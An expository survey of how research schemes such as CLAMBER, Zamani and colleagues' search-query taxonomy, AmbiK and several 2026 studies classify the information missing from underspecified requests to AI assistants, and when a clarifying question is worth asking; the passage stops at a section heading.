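# Classifying underspecified instructions by the kind of information they leave out

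## The four categories and where they come from

An underspecified instruction leaves out information needed to know which response would satisfy the person who gave it. For example, "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" leaves out what the mother likes, what she already owns and how much the person wants to spend, and a good list for one mother may be useless for another. People often give requests like this to AI assistants, which are built on large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next).

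An assistant that receives this request can guess, for instance by listing scarves and scented candles, or hedge with a long list that covers many kinds of mother. It can also state an assumption, such as a budget of fifty dollars and a fondness for gardening, and answer on that basis so that the person can correct it. Or it can ask a clarifying question to get missing information from the person before it answers or acts. Asking takes up the person's time, and is needless if the assistant could have answered well without it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Under that wording, which of the two is better depends on the situation.

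*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) divides clarification into three tasks: deciding whether to ask, writing the question, and using the answer. The tasks depend on one another, because a question is worth asking only if the assistant can use the answer. Classifying missing information is mainly useful for the first two. If there are only a few recognisable kinds, an assistant could check whether a request lacks any of them and ask for what is missing.

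### The CLAMBER scheme

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known classification of this sort for language models. It is a benchmark of about 12,000 queries, each labelled as ambiguous or not and, if ambiguous, paired with a suitable clarifying question. It uses "ambiguous" broadly, to cover requests with two or more readings that call for different responses (the ordinary sense), requests with one plain reading but a missing detail, and requests that a particular model lacks the knowledge to handle.

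Three of their examples show how much these cases differ. "Tell me about the source of Nile" could concern the river or a board game of that name, so the problem is a phrase with two meanings. "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" may confuse a model with information about a Google Chromecast and a Samsung Chromebook but not a Samsung Chromecast, so the problem is the model's knowledge. The request for gifts has neither problem. Even a model with perfect English and an encyclopaedic knowledge of shops could lack information about what this mother likes, which has to come from the person asking or from some record about them.

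To organise such cases, Zhang and colleagues borrowed an input–process–output framework that Pinsonneault and Kraemer had used in 1989 to evaluate collaborative systems. They consider two aspects of a query, understanding the input and completing the task, and define eight categories grouped under three dimensions.

The Epistemic Misalignment dimension covers clashes between a query and the model's own knowledge. It contains the categories *unfamiliar*, which the Chromecast query illustrates, and *contradiction*. In the example of a contradiction, the model must output X if a sentence mentions something from an unnamed category and Y if it does not. "The critic is in the restaurant" gets X and "The butterfly is in the river" gets Y, and the model must then label "The boar is in the theatre". If the hidden category is humans, the answer is Y. If it is indoor locations, the answer is X. Both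 rules fit the examples, so the query is ambiguous but not strictly contradictory.

Linguistic Ambiguity, also on the input side, includes *lexical* ambiguity (the source of the Nile) and *semantic* ambiguity, where a lack of context allows more than one interpretation. The example of semantic ambiguity is "When did he land on the moon?", which calls for asking who "he" is. A missing referent is also missing information in the everyday sense, but Zhang and colleagues class it as a problem of language because the sentence cannot be interpreted until the referent is known.

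The remaining dimension, Aleatoric Output, contains the four categories discussed here. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin word for a dice player, and statisticians use it for uncertainty that adding to a model's knowledge would not remove. CLAMBER uses it for well-formed queries whose correct output is undetermined because an essential element is missing. The categories differ in which element is missing.

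| Category | What is missing | Example query | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ("who" or "whom") | Personal details, such as expertise | Suggest me some gifts for my mother. | What specific preferences does your mother have? |
| Spatial ("where") | Spatial information, such as a departure place | Tell me how to reach New York. | Where do you start from? |
| Temporal ("when") | Temporal elements, such as specific dates | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | Which year of the World Cup are you referring to? |
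| Task-specific ("what") | Any other element | Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy? | Which version: TV series, 2014 film, or Telltale Series? |

The queries in these four categories come from two existing collections, and the team sorted them into the categories at least partly by hand.

Zhang and colleagues call the personal category "who" in their overview of the scheme and "whom" in the definition itself. The categories are distinguished by the kind of fact that would complete the request, not by the question word. For example, a good question about the mother's tastes begins with "what", although the missing information is personal, and the example query for the task-specific category begins with "who".

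The "what" category is a catch-all, which Zhang and colleagues define as "the remaining types". Their overview describes it as missing "task-specific elements" and gives the example "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?", where the asker may mean the actress or the character. They never say which elements of a task these are, so a missing budget, file format, level of detail or book edition would all count. Someone who learns that a request has a "when" gap knows roughly what to ask, but a "what" label only rules out the other three categories.

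*Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) reviews earlier work on search queries and notes that no classification in this area is generally accepted. One scheme it describes, drawn from a set of ambiguous conversational questions called Abg-CoQA, has four types: unclear pronouns, questions whose interpretation depends on time, questions that allow several answers, and references that fit more than one event. The time type resembles CLAMBER's "when" and the pronoun type resembles its "semantic", but the scheme has no separate types for personal or spatial information. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier schemes were fragmentary and took no account of language models. But they address the second problem with Epistemic Misalignment; the four categories of missing information are older than the models that CLAMBER tests.

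### The web-search study behind the scheme

Zhang and colleagues cite *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* (Zamani, Dumais and colleagues, 2020) as the inspiration for those four categories. That study, by researchers at Microsoft, was about web search, where a query may be a single word.

The researchers looked at thousands of query reformulations from the logs of the Bing search engine. A reformulation is a pair of successive queries from the same person, and the useful ones add something: a person types "trec", is dissatisfied, and types "trec conference". The reasoning was that whatever people add on the second attempt was missing from the first, so the additions show what a search engine might have asked about. From them Zamani and colleagues derived four main types of clarification:

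- *Disambiguation*, for queries that could refer to different things. "Trec" may be the Text Retrieval Conference or the Texas Real Estate Commission.
- *Preference*, for queries that are not ambiguous but that a question could make more precise.
- *Topic*, for queries that are too broad, where the person may want a sub-topic or may have a recent news event in mind.
- *Comparison*, where it may help to set one thing beside another, such as two gaming consoles.

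Preference has four subdivisions, each corresponding to a question. Personal information ("for whom") includes gender, age, language and expertise, so "sneakers" can be narrowed to "for women" or "for kids". Spatial information ("where") includes details such as the neighbourhood where someone wants an apartment. Temporal information ("when") includes details such as whether someone means the 2019 or 2020 edition of a conference. Purpose ("for what purpose") includes whether someone searching for "apartment" wants to rent or buy.

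Three of CLAMBER's four categories closely follow those of Zamani and colleagues, down to "expertise" as an example of a personal detail. The fourth, the task-specific category, is a catch-all. Zamani and colleagues had no catch-all, only a narrow category for the purpose of the search. CLAMBER's category covers purpose along with much that the earlier scheme would have put in other categories. One example is the Thanos query. *Guardians of the Galaxy* is the title of a television series, a film and a game, so the query looks much more like "trec" than "apartment".

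CLAMBER also treats missing preferences as more serious gaps. Zamani and colleagues explicitly classed a query that needed a preference clarification as not ambiguous, and treated the question as an optional refinement. CLAMBER labels the same kind of query "ambiguous", describes it as lacking something "essential", and requires the model to ask a question. Its scheme therefore depends on a judgement that the older one did not require, about whether a particular request for gifts needs a question before any answer.

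A search engine can ask a question and answer at the same time. Bing showed its clarifying question, with clickable answers, alongside the ordinary results. In a study, five people who tried the feature on set tasks did not feel that irrelevant questions made the search worse, which Zamani and colleagues attributed to the good results on the same page. An online experiment with 2.5 million users in each group compared a clarifying question with the fixed heading "select one to refine your search", both above a set of suggested answers. The version with the question drew about 49% more engagement, measured by clicks. This is good evidence that people will use a question they can ignore and still get results, but weaker evidence about assistants that hold back their answer until the person replies.

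Zamani and colleagues also turned their scheme into five question templates. The most general is "What do you want to know about QUERY?", where QUERY stands for the person's own words. A program chose a template based on what people usually added to the query. If at least roughly 70% of the additions were of one personal type, such as gender, and the query named a product, such as "running shoes", the program asked "Who are you shopping for?" If the additions were mostly of some other single type, it asked "What ... are you looking for?" and filled in the name of the type. Only personal information had its own templates, while place and time shared one with everything else that people commonly add. This is easy to miss in *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), which retells the study and describes the templates as based on the taxonomy.

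Zamani and colleagues added that reformulations of the same query may fall into several categories, and the book-length survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) makes the same point about the needs behind a query. The survey also cautions that a system should consider whether it needs private information before asking for it, which is especially relevant to the personal category.

### Slots, frames and robots

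Asking for missing details by type is much older than either scheme. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the practice to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. GUS used a frame, a form that lists everything the program has to know. Each entry, called a slot, accepts only one type of value (a city, a date, a time) and has its own question. If the city of origin is missing, the program asks "From what city are you leaving?", and if the departure date is missing, it asks "What day would you like to leave?" The simplest policy is to keep asking until the form is full, then query the database and report the result. If the person volunteers a detail, the program skips that question. *Dialog system design* (Maas, 2022) reproduces a conversation in which the client says he wants to go to San Diego on May 28, and GUS next asks what time he wants to leave.

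According to Jurafsky and Martin, most commercial assistants used pre-written questions of this kind until quite recently. A designer lists the slots in advance, so the assistant never has to identify what sort of information is missing, but it can handle only a narrow range of tasks. GUS, for example, could plan only a simple return trip to one city in California.

*Your instruction may be crisp, but not clear to me!* (Pramanick, Sarkar and Bhattacharya, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot that takes typed orders. The system first works out the type of task, such as bringing an object or switching a device on, and then checks which arguments (the details that this type of task requires) it has. If the source location is missing, it asks "From where do I Verb it?", with a suitable verb filled in. If the device is missing, it asks "Which device do I turn on/off?" Before asking, it consults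 a knowledge base that describes the robot and its surroundings, so a robot that already holds the cup doesn't need to ask where the cup is.

The system handles an unclear verb separately from a missing argument. "Put on the display" might mean switching the display on or placing it somewhere, so the robot asks the user to confirm one meaning: "Do you want me to turn on the display?" It looks for missing arguments only after the task is settled.

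In a test on 431 tasks, a program stood in for the human and gave correct answers. A version of the system that asked nothing produced workable plans for 183 tasks, and a version that asked for every argument the instruction did not mention produced them for 334. The full system, which also used its knowledge base and worked out what pronouns referred to, produced them for 392. Most of the improvement came from asking about missing details, but a good part came from information the robot could find for itself.

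A general-purpose assistant has no such list of slots, since nobody can write a frame for every request. The four categories can be seen as a substitute for one. They make up a very short form, meant to fit any request, with three slots of a fixed type and one that accepts anything.

### Measures and training methods

Studies of clarifying questions rely on a few standard measures. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It can flatter a model that has learned nothing, so researchers often report F1 as well, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (how many of the flagged cases are right) with recall (how many of the right cases the model flags):

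F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 200 ambiguous and 200 clear queries, and a model labels all of them ambiguous. Its accuracy is 50%. Its precision on ambiguous queries is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is about 67 even though it cannot tell the two kinds of query apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore use weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size. The model scores 0 on clear queries, so its weighted F1 is about 33. They chose weighted F1 partly to discourage excessive clarification.

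An agreement coefficient measures how much more often people who label the same items agree than they would by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, for two labellers, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two people who agree on 80% of items, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but compares disagreements, and it can handle more than two labellers and missing labels.

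In supervised fine-tuning, a model that already handles language trains further on examples of requests with good responses, which makes it more likely to produce similar responses. In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two responses is better, and training makes that response more likely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the usual combination of these methods pushes models to answer every query, even one they should question.

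In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating example responses. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Zamani and colleagues combined this with imitation in 2020. Their template program wrote questions for more than 500 million search queries, and a neural network learned to reproduce the questions for a sample of 100,000 queries. Networks trained this way tend to fall back on the most common questions, so they then rewarded the network according to an estimate of how likely a question and its suggested answers were to clarify what the person wanted. Human judges rated 27.6% of the template program's questions as good, compared with 32.8% for the imitating network and 38.0% for the rewarded network. Only the rewarded network showed a statistically significant improvement in the overall quality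 score.

That reward was a formula computed from search logs. With language models, researchers can let the conversation continue and reward a question for what it leads to. They usually replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that holds the missing information and answers the assistant's questions.

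## Whether the categories divide missing information cleanly

A good classification is exclusive (each item belongs in only one category) and exhaustive (every item belongs in some category). It also follows a single principle, so that its categories are real alternatives. CLAMBER's four categories come fairly close to meeting these criteria when applied to individual missing details, but they meet them much less well when applied to whole requests, because one request can lack several details at once.

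### One request, several gaps

"Suggest me some gifts for my mother" lacks at least four details, and each belongs in a different category.

| Missing detail | Category | How it could change the response |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's interests | Personal | A keen gardener and a keen reader would enjoy different presents. |
| The budget | Task-specific | A list of jewellery is no use to someone with twenty dollars to spend. |
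| The delivery address | Spatial | Shops, postage and customs rules vary from place to place. |
| The date of the occasion | Temporal | A birthday tomorrow rules out anything that takes a week to arrive. |

Some missing details matter more than others, depending on the task. An assistant that only suggests gifts has little use for a full address, but one that also places the order needs it.

Zhang and colleagues file the request under the personal category alone and pair it with a question about the mother's interests. They treat a nearly identical request, "Give me some Mother's Day gift ideas", differently in one of their prompts. That prompt includes a human annotator's analysis of the request, written to show a model how to reason about ambiguity. The annotator listed three unknowns: the mother's interests, the budget and the giver's relationship to her. The example question that follows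 covers interests and budget, which fall into two categories. In a shorter version of the prompt, without the analysis, the question covers only her interests and wishes.

Other examples also lack more than one kind of information. For part of the benchmark, the team had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 assign each ambiguous instruction a single type. The prompt's example of missing temporal information is "Make a restaurant reservation", which leaves out the time but also the restaurant, the town and the number of guests. Its example of missing spatial information is "How to reach a destination", which leaves out the starting point but also doesn't name the destination.

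One remedy is to give each request every label that applies, so the gift request would get all four. But a request can have several gaps of the same kind. "How to reach a destination" has two spatial gaps and would get only one spatial label. It is more exact to list a request's gaps and label each one.

Some recent work on narrower tasks allows more than one label per request. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of questions about tables, records each problem with a question's scope as a triple of slot content, slot type and error type. If a question omits a required city, the content is blank, the slot type is "City" and the error type is "Missing". *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 112 badly underspecified reports of software problems from SWE-Bench, a benchmark for programming assistants. It found six kinds of missing information, each in between 3% and 65% of the reports, and the most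 common was information about the error itself. Reports often had several gaps, so the study gives the share of reports with each kind instead of assigning each report to one category. *Clarifying Ambiguities*, which sorts queries by what a clarifying question should do to them, likewise gives "mirror effect in small room" two types, because a question could either broaden the search or narrow it.

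The choice of label affects how researchers score people and models. Suppose the official label for the gift request is "personal" and someone answers "task-specific" because the budget is missing. That person has found a real gap, but a test with one correct label counts the answer as an error. Clarifying questions can be marked down in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues' human judges saw each query's category when they rated a model's question, and they could mark the question as addressing the wrong aspect. They might have marked a question about the budget that way.

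Listing an instruction's gaps, instead of giving it a single label, also shows the need to choose which gap to ask about first. Few people would put up with four questions before seeing a gift idea. The categories don't help with this choice, because a spatial gap isn't inherently more or less urgent than a temporal one.

### Overlap between the categories themselves

Labelling gaps instead of requests removes most, but not all, of the overlap. The mother's birthday is both a date and a fact about her, and the giver's home address is both a place and a personal detail. CLAMBER partly solves this problem because its "what" category covers "the remaining types" and so applies only when the other three categories do not. It has no rule for choosing among "who", "where" and "when".

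The boundary of the task-specific catch-all is also not firm. Zhang and colleagues treat "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" as a temporal case, and the Thanos query about *Guardians of the Galaxy* as a task-specific one. In both, the person names something that exists in several versions, and a year would pick out a World Cup just as it would pick out the 2014 film. The World Cup query may even have a second gap, since there are men's and women's tournaments. Zhang and colleagues offer two clarifying questions for it. Answering the one about the year would leave that second gap open, while answering the one about which World Cup the person means could close both.

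Another query in the benchmark is a request for the steps to buy a new pair of shoes. The reference question is about where the person wants to buy them, online or offline. It is unclear whether a website counts as a place under the spatial category.

The catch-all category, "what", makes the four categories exhaustive for well-formed requests, but it groups together many different kinds of missing information. It is the largest category, with 1,255 (38%) of the 3,283 ambiguous queries that CLAMBER places in the four. The share would probably be higher in specialised work. Almost everything missing from a software report, such as the error message or the expected output, would fall under "what". *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks for AI agents, divides missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context, and most of that would be "what" as well.

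The categories also mix principles. "Who", "where" and "when" describe the subject of the missing fact, while "what" means only that the subject is something else. The other half of CLAMBER's scheme sorts queries by what causes the problem, such as a word with two meanings or an unfamiliar name. The same query can be sorted by both cause and subject, so it can fit more than one category. For example, someone who asks for the capital of Georgia has used a name with two meanings and has also left out which place they mean. CLAMBER's definitions would probably make this a lexical case, but "spatial" would also be a reasonable label.

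### When a missing detail makes a request ambiguous

The gift request also leaves out, among other things, the mother's age, her shoe size, whether she already has a scarf, and whether the present needs wrapping. All of these gaps fit the four categories, but the categories do not help anyone decide which gaps matter. Zhang and colleagues apply the categories only to requests that lack "essential elements", and they give no test for what is essential.

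*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that CLAMBER and two later schemes list types of ambiguity without a criterion for when a query is ambiguous at all. It says the types therefore overlap, and annotators have no principled way to choose between them.

Their own criterion is logical conflict. A query is ambiguous if its valid answers include two that "cannot be jointly satisfied under a single interpretation". If all its valid answers are compatible, it is unambiguous, however many there are. They divide each side in two, which gives four classes:

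- *Surface-detectable ambiguity*: the wording is visibly broken or incomplete, and different ways of completing it would lead to conflicting answers.
- *Knowledge-dependent ambiguity*: the query is well formed, but someone needs to know about the world to notice its conflicting readings.
- *Closed unambiguity*: the answers converge on one fact or a limited set of facts.
- *Open unambiguity*: one reading allows many compatible answers.

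They illustrate the classes with four queries and compare the result with the labels they think CLAMBER would assign.

| Query | Valid answers | Class under logical conflict | CLAMBER label, according to Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the" | Depends how the sentence ends | Surface-detectable ambiguity | None |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Tbilisi or Atlanta | Knowledge-dependent ambiguity | Lexical |
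| Where is the Colosseum? | Rome, Italy, Europe | Closed unambiguity | None |
| How should I organise my desk? | Many compatible tips | Open unambiguity | "What" and "whom" |

The desk query supports the charge of overlap, since it fits two of the four categories. The charge of poor coverage is weaker. CLAMBER has no place for "what is the", because its four categories apply only to well-formed input, but such queries may be rare. Lee and colleagues searched a collection of 10.4 million web queries for signs of broken wording and found about 124,000 candidates. They checked 6,336 by hand and confirmed 1,511. At that rate, the whole collection would contain roughly 30,000 such queries, or 0.3%, plus any that the search missed. The missing label for the Colosseum question is not a fault, because the question is clear and CLAMBER marks clear queries separately.

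To apply the criterion, Lee and colleagues ask whether two answers could appear in one response without making either "incorrect, irrelevant, or misleading". If so, the answers belong to the same interpretation. Three rules follow:

- Items on a list belong together, such as the several places where a film crew worked.
- So do answers at different levels of detail. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" has a mountain, a state and a country among its answers, and all three describe one location.
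- So do different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist for a question about who sings a song.

They then relabelled part of AmbigNQ, a collection of factual questions that counts a question as ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations. They drew 2,000 questions and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, 206 went from ambiguous to unambiguous, and only 15 went the other way. Their totals imply that about 605 of the remaining questions had been ambiguous under the old labels, so roughly a third of those were relabelled as unambiguous. If Lee and colleagues are right, an assistant that followed the old labels would ask many unnecessary clarifying questions.

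Their classes do seem easier to tell apart. Two of the researchers independently labelled 150 queries and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. However, they had devised the scheme themselves, and 50 of the queries were surface-detectable, a class that includes strings of random letters. A model also detected ambiguity better with their classes in its prompt than with CLAMBER's, though the researchers scored it against their own labels.

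This has large implications for CLAMBER, which took its queries for the four categories from AmbigNQ's parent project and from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions written by people. Lee and colleagues also used Dolly, and classed 948 of the 1,013 queries they took from it as open unambiguous and only four as ambiguous. The request for Mother's Day gifts comes from Dolly, and it would almost certainly be unambiguous under their definition, because a scarf and a cookery book can both be good ideas.

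### Compatible answers that serve a person badly

An unambiguous query can still leave out information needed to answer it well. Suppose someone asks how to organise a desk and gets ten sensible tips, half of them about drawers. The tips don't conflict with one another, so the query is unambiguous by Lee and colleagues' definition. But it is also underspecified, because the person hasn't said whether the desk has drawers, and if it has none, half the tips are useless.

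*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. A request is ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the person wants to pose, and underspecified when the problem is clear but the assistant lacks facts about the person's particular case. According to the study, underspecification is harder to notice because the competing readings are present in an ambiguous request, whereas nothing in an underspecified request shows that a fact is missing.

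The number of readings a request has does not determine whether its possible answers conflict. "How much paracetamol can I give my child?" has one reading, but its possible answers conflict because the right dose for a toddler is wrong for a teenager. The gift request also has one reading, but its possible answers are compatible. The question about the capital of Georgia has two readings and conflicting answers. A test for conflict would flag the paracetamol and Georgia questions, while a test for multiple readings would flag only the Georgia question. Neither test would flag both the paracetamol question and the gift request, the two that need a personal detail.

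The criterion itself also has a problem. The single response "Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the state" contains nothing false or misleading. If it still fails the test for belonging together, the reason must be that half of it is irrelevant to the person who asked. But most of a long list of gifts is also irrelevant to any particular mother. If irrelevance counts against combining the two answers about Georgia, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count against combining the gifts in one list.

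Lee and colleagues could reply that a list is good enough, since someone who knows their mother can skim twenty ideas and pick one, which may be quicker than answering a question. This is a strong point when the response is short and easy to judge, but much weaker when the assistant has to act on a single option, such as buying the gift, or does a lot of work before the person sees anything. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web at length and write reports. Missing details made the answers worse for a large proportion of underspecified queries, and the agents most often went ahead without acknowledging a gap. When they did acknowledge one, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking, which did not reliably improve the answer.

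Even the classification of the Colosseum question is open to dispute. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) calls a question underspecified if one of its expressions could apply at different levels of detail or from different perspectives. "Where" in the Colosseum question seems to qualify. A child with a geography worksheet may want the answer "Italy", which wouldn't help a tourist already in Rome.

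The data behind the logical-conflict criterion cannot settle this dispute, because Lee and colleagues left out many of the relevant cases. They excluded queries whose answers depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", or change over time. This made the labels stable, which is a reasonable aim for a benchmark, but it also removed many of the queries for which an assistant would most need to know who is asking, or when.

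### Sorting gaps by whether to ask

A different approach is to classify gaps by what the assistant should do about them. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) does this for a kitchen robot. Its dataset has 1,000 pairs of almost identical instructions, and one instruction in each pair omits a detail. Each pair comes with a list of the objects in the kitchen, a clarifying question and an answer.

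Under one definition, an instruction is ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. Ambiguity therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the words. For example, "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in a kitchen with three cups but clear in a kitchen with one.

Ivanova and colleagues then divide the ambiguous instructions by the knowledge needed to resolve them:

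- *Human preferences* (42% of pairs). The robot must pour coffee into a mug, and there is a glass one and a ceramic one. Only the person knows which they want, so the robot should ask.
- *Common sense knowledge* (42.5%). The robot must crack two eggs into a blender, and there are chicken eggs and goose eggs. Most people would use chicken eggs, so the robot should usually get on with it.
- *Safety* (15.5%). The robot must heat food on a plate, and only some plates are safe in a microwave. It should usually know the rule without asking.

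The percentages reflect how the team built the dataset, so they don't show how common each category is in real kitchens. Annotators chose among three versions of each instruction and looked at the safety version first because good safety versions were hard to find.

The reasoning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation cooperate by saying as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone who asks for a salad does not mention washing the vegetables, because everyone knows to do it, but would have to say so if they wanted them unwashed.

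Ivanova and colleagues considered sorting by subject and rejected it. They were criticizing an earlier robotics dataset, but their objection also applies to CLAMBER. They point out that uncertainty about a place and uncertainty about an object leave a robot in the same position, since it needs clarification either way. They add that one could invent endless classes, such as the manner of an action, its speed, or an object's temporary location, and that these classes overlap.

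Their own classes also overlap. The instructions to annotators include the example of a robot that has to decide whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, which could be a matter of safety, common sense or preference. The instructions suggest imagining the same request from a stranger and ruling out preference if you would not ask. They describe the boundary between safety and common sense as "conditional" and leave the annotator to decide how dangerous unwashed vegetables are. Annotators had to choose one type, and each task was meant to contain only one ambiguity, so the labels are exclusive partly because the team left out requests with several gaps.

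The whole approach is also limited because, under the stranger test, an annotator labels a gap as a preference after deciding that it calls for a question. An assistant can't use the label to decide whether to ask, since it has to make that decision before it can assign the label. CLAMBER's categories avoid this problem because an assistant can see that a date is missing without knowing whether the date matters.

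In the team's tests, models showed little sign of deciding well when to ask for help. The team tried five methods with four language models, none newer than 2024, and no combination asked clearly more often about preferences than about other cases. With one method, GPT-4 never asked for help, while Llama 2, an older open model, asked for help with 56% of the preference cases and 58% of the perfectly clear instructions. Ivanova and colleagues note that an obvious question is less of a nuisance if it concerns safety, but their measure of correct help-seeking counts every safety question as a mistake.

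An assistant could use the two schemes together, with CLAMBER's categories to work out what to ask and AmbiK's to work out whether to ask it. A spatial gap can be a matter of preference (which table to lay) or of common sense (where to put the dirty plates). For the gift request, the mother's interests and the budget are both preferences in AmbiK's sense, but AmbiK contains no similar requests. Each of its instructions has one intended interpretation, and the team excluded requests such as "Bring me something sweet", which several different responses could satisfy.

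### Formal conditions on a clarification

The schemes so far classify gaps without defining what counts as filling one. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) attempt a definition. They use "clarification" to mean a reworded version of the original question that picks out one reading, not a question the assistant asks. Their main example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

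Let x be the original question and W(x) the set of its correct answers. A clarification c has to meet two conditions, and a third says when two clarifications count as the same:

1. *Uniqueness*: c has exactly one correct answer, y(c).
2. *Faithfulness*: that answer is also a correct answer to the original question, so y(c) belongs to W(x). "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is precise, but fails this condition.
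3. *Answer equivalence*: two clarifications c and c′ are equivalent if and only if y(c) = y(c′). It makes no difference whether someone writes "the snake" or "Kaa".

Tang and colleagues use these conditions to prove that correct answers and classes of equivalent clarifications match one to one, provided that every correct answer has at least one clarification. Uniqueness and faithfulness ensure that each class corresponds to a single answer in W(x), the set of correct answers. Two classes cannot share an answer, because answer equivalence would make them the same class. Every correct answer has a class because it has at least one clarification. A question is then ambiguous when W(x) has more than one member.

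This provides a test that CLAMBER lacks. A missing detail matters only if filling it in differently would change the answer. Tang and colleagues used the conditions to clean up 96 questions from the AmbigNQ project and added four questions of their own. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", the original annotators had written six clarifications. The answer to four of them was Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced the song, and the answer to the other two was Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it, so only two classes remained.

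The cleaning also cast doubt on some apparent temporal gaps. Annotators had split "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" by year. Tang and colleagues removed the question because "latest" already has one answer, and adding a year changes what the person asked. CLAMBER drew on the same project for its "when" queries, so it may include similar cases.

The conditions don't specify what a gap must be about, and the Jungle Book question shows why that might be sensible. Giving the year, 1967 or 2016, resolves the question, which makes the gap look temporal. Specifying "the animated film" or "the live-action remake" also resolves it, which makes the gap look task-specific. Under answer equivalence, the two wordings are the same clarification, so "when" and "what" differ only in wording.

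Tang and colleagues also distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity a particular model can act on. A model with information about only the 2016 film can't offer a second answer and has no basis for asking a clarifying question. Lee and colleagues object to definitions that depend on the model, because its successor may have more information. This disagreement matters most for questions of fact and much less for the gift request, since better general knowledge wouldn't include what this mother likes.

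The conditions for a valid clarification depend only on answers, so a question with an unrelated meaning could meet them, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "Who played Black Widow in *The Avengers*?" has one answer, Scarlett Johansson. She also voiced the snake in the 2016 *Jungle Book*, so the Black Widow question passes as a clarification of the question about the snake. Tang and colleagues say this does not happen in practice, because their method is given the original question when it writes each clarification.

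The other weakness is more serious for everyday requests. Requiring a unique answer works for questions of fact, but "Suggest some gifts under fifty dollars for my mother, who likes gardening and has a birthday next week" still has many good answers. Filling all four gaps would not reduce them to one, so on a strict reading the gift request has no valid clarifications. It would be better to use a weaker condition, under which a detail matters if different values would call for different sets of good responses. By that test the mother's interests and the budget clearly matter, and the address matters only if it changes what the giver can buy or send. But annotators applying the test must judge which responses are good for a particular person, and those who see only the request have to guess.

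## How the category labels were made and how far people agree on them

The queries for CLAMBER's four categories came from two collections, neither of which recorded what kind of information a request lacked. Zhang and colleagues added the categories afterwards, partly with GPT-4, and could not ask the people who made the requests what they had meant.

### How each query got its category

One source was AmbigQA (the parent project of AmbigNQ), whose questions people had typed into Google. Zhang and colleagues labelled a question ambiguous if AmbigQA gave several answers to it and unambiguous if it gave only one. For the ambiguous questions, they reused clarifying questions that Lee, Kim and colleagues had published with *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, which covers 5,653 ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the queries into the four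 categories by hand, guided by key words in the clarifying questions. For example, "Who played kelly on the drew carey show?" comes with the clarifying question "Which role: Kellie Newmark, Marlo Kelly, Grace Kelly, or Kelly Walker?" The key word is presumably "role", which would point to the task-specific category.

Sorting by key words is quick and probably fairly consistent, but the category then depends on how somebody phrased a question for an earlier project. For the Jungle Book question, "Which year?" would suggest "when", while "Which version?" would suggest "what".

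The other source was Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions. Zhang and colleagues took instructions from its open-question section and asked GPT-4 whether each was ambiguous. If so, GPT-4 had to name one of the four types and write a clarifying question. The prompt's example of missing task-related information was "convert string to int", which leaves out the programming language.

The main text and the appendix describe the next step slightly differently. In the main text, people verify GPT-4's judgement and then sort the ambiguous queries into categories, while in the appendix GPT-4 does the sorting. GPT-4 probably proposed a category and people confirmed or changed it. Checking a proposed category is easier than choosing one from scratch, but a checker may accept a doubtful label because it is defensible.

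The prompt also directs GPT-4 to rewrite any instruction it finds clear so that the instruction falls into one of the four types. The label on such a rewrite is probably accurate, since GPT-4 made the gap on purpose, but the result is no longer a request that a person wrote. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether any rewrites entered the benchmark, or how many queries came from each source.

The team ended up with 1,255 task-specific, 779 temporal, 762 personal and 487 spatial queries. All four categories share one set of 3,884 unambiguous queries, because the team found it hard to write clear queries that belonged to a particular category. The semantic category instead pairs ambiguous queries with similar sentences that have only one sensible reading. For example, one of its ambiguous queries doesn't specify whether Matthew or Joshua asked for more food. A temporal equivalent would pair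 the Argentina question with a version that includes a year. Without such pairs, a model that treats temporal queries differently from clear ones may be responding to their topic or style rather than to the missing date.

### What the quality checks covered

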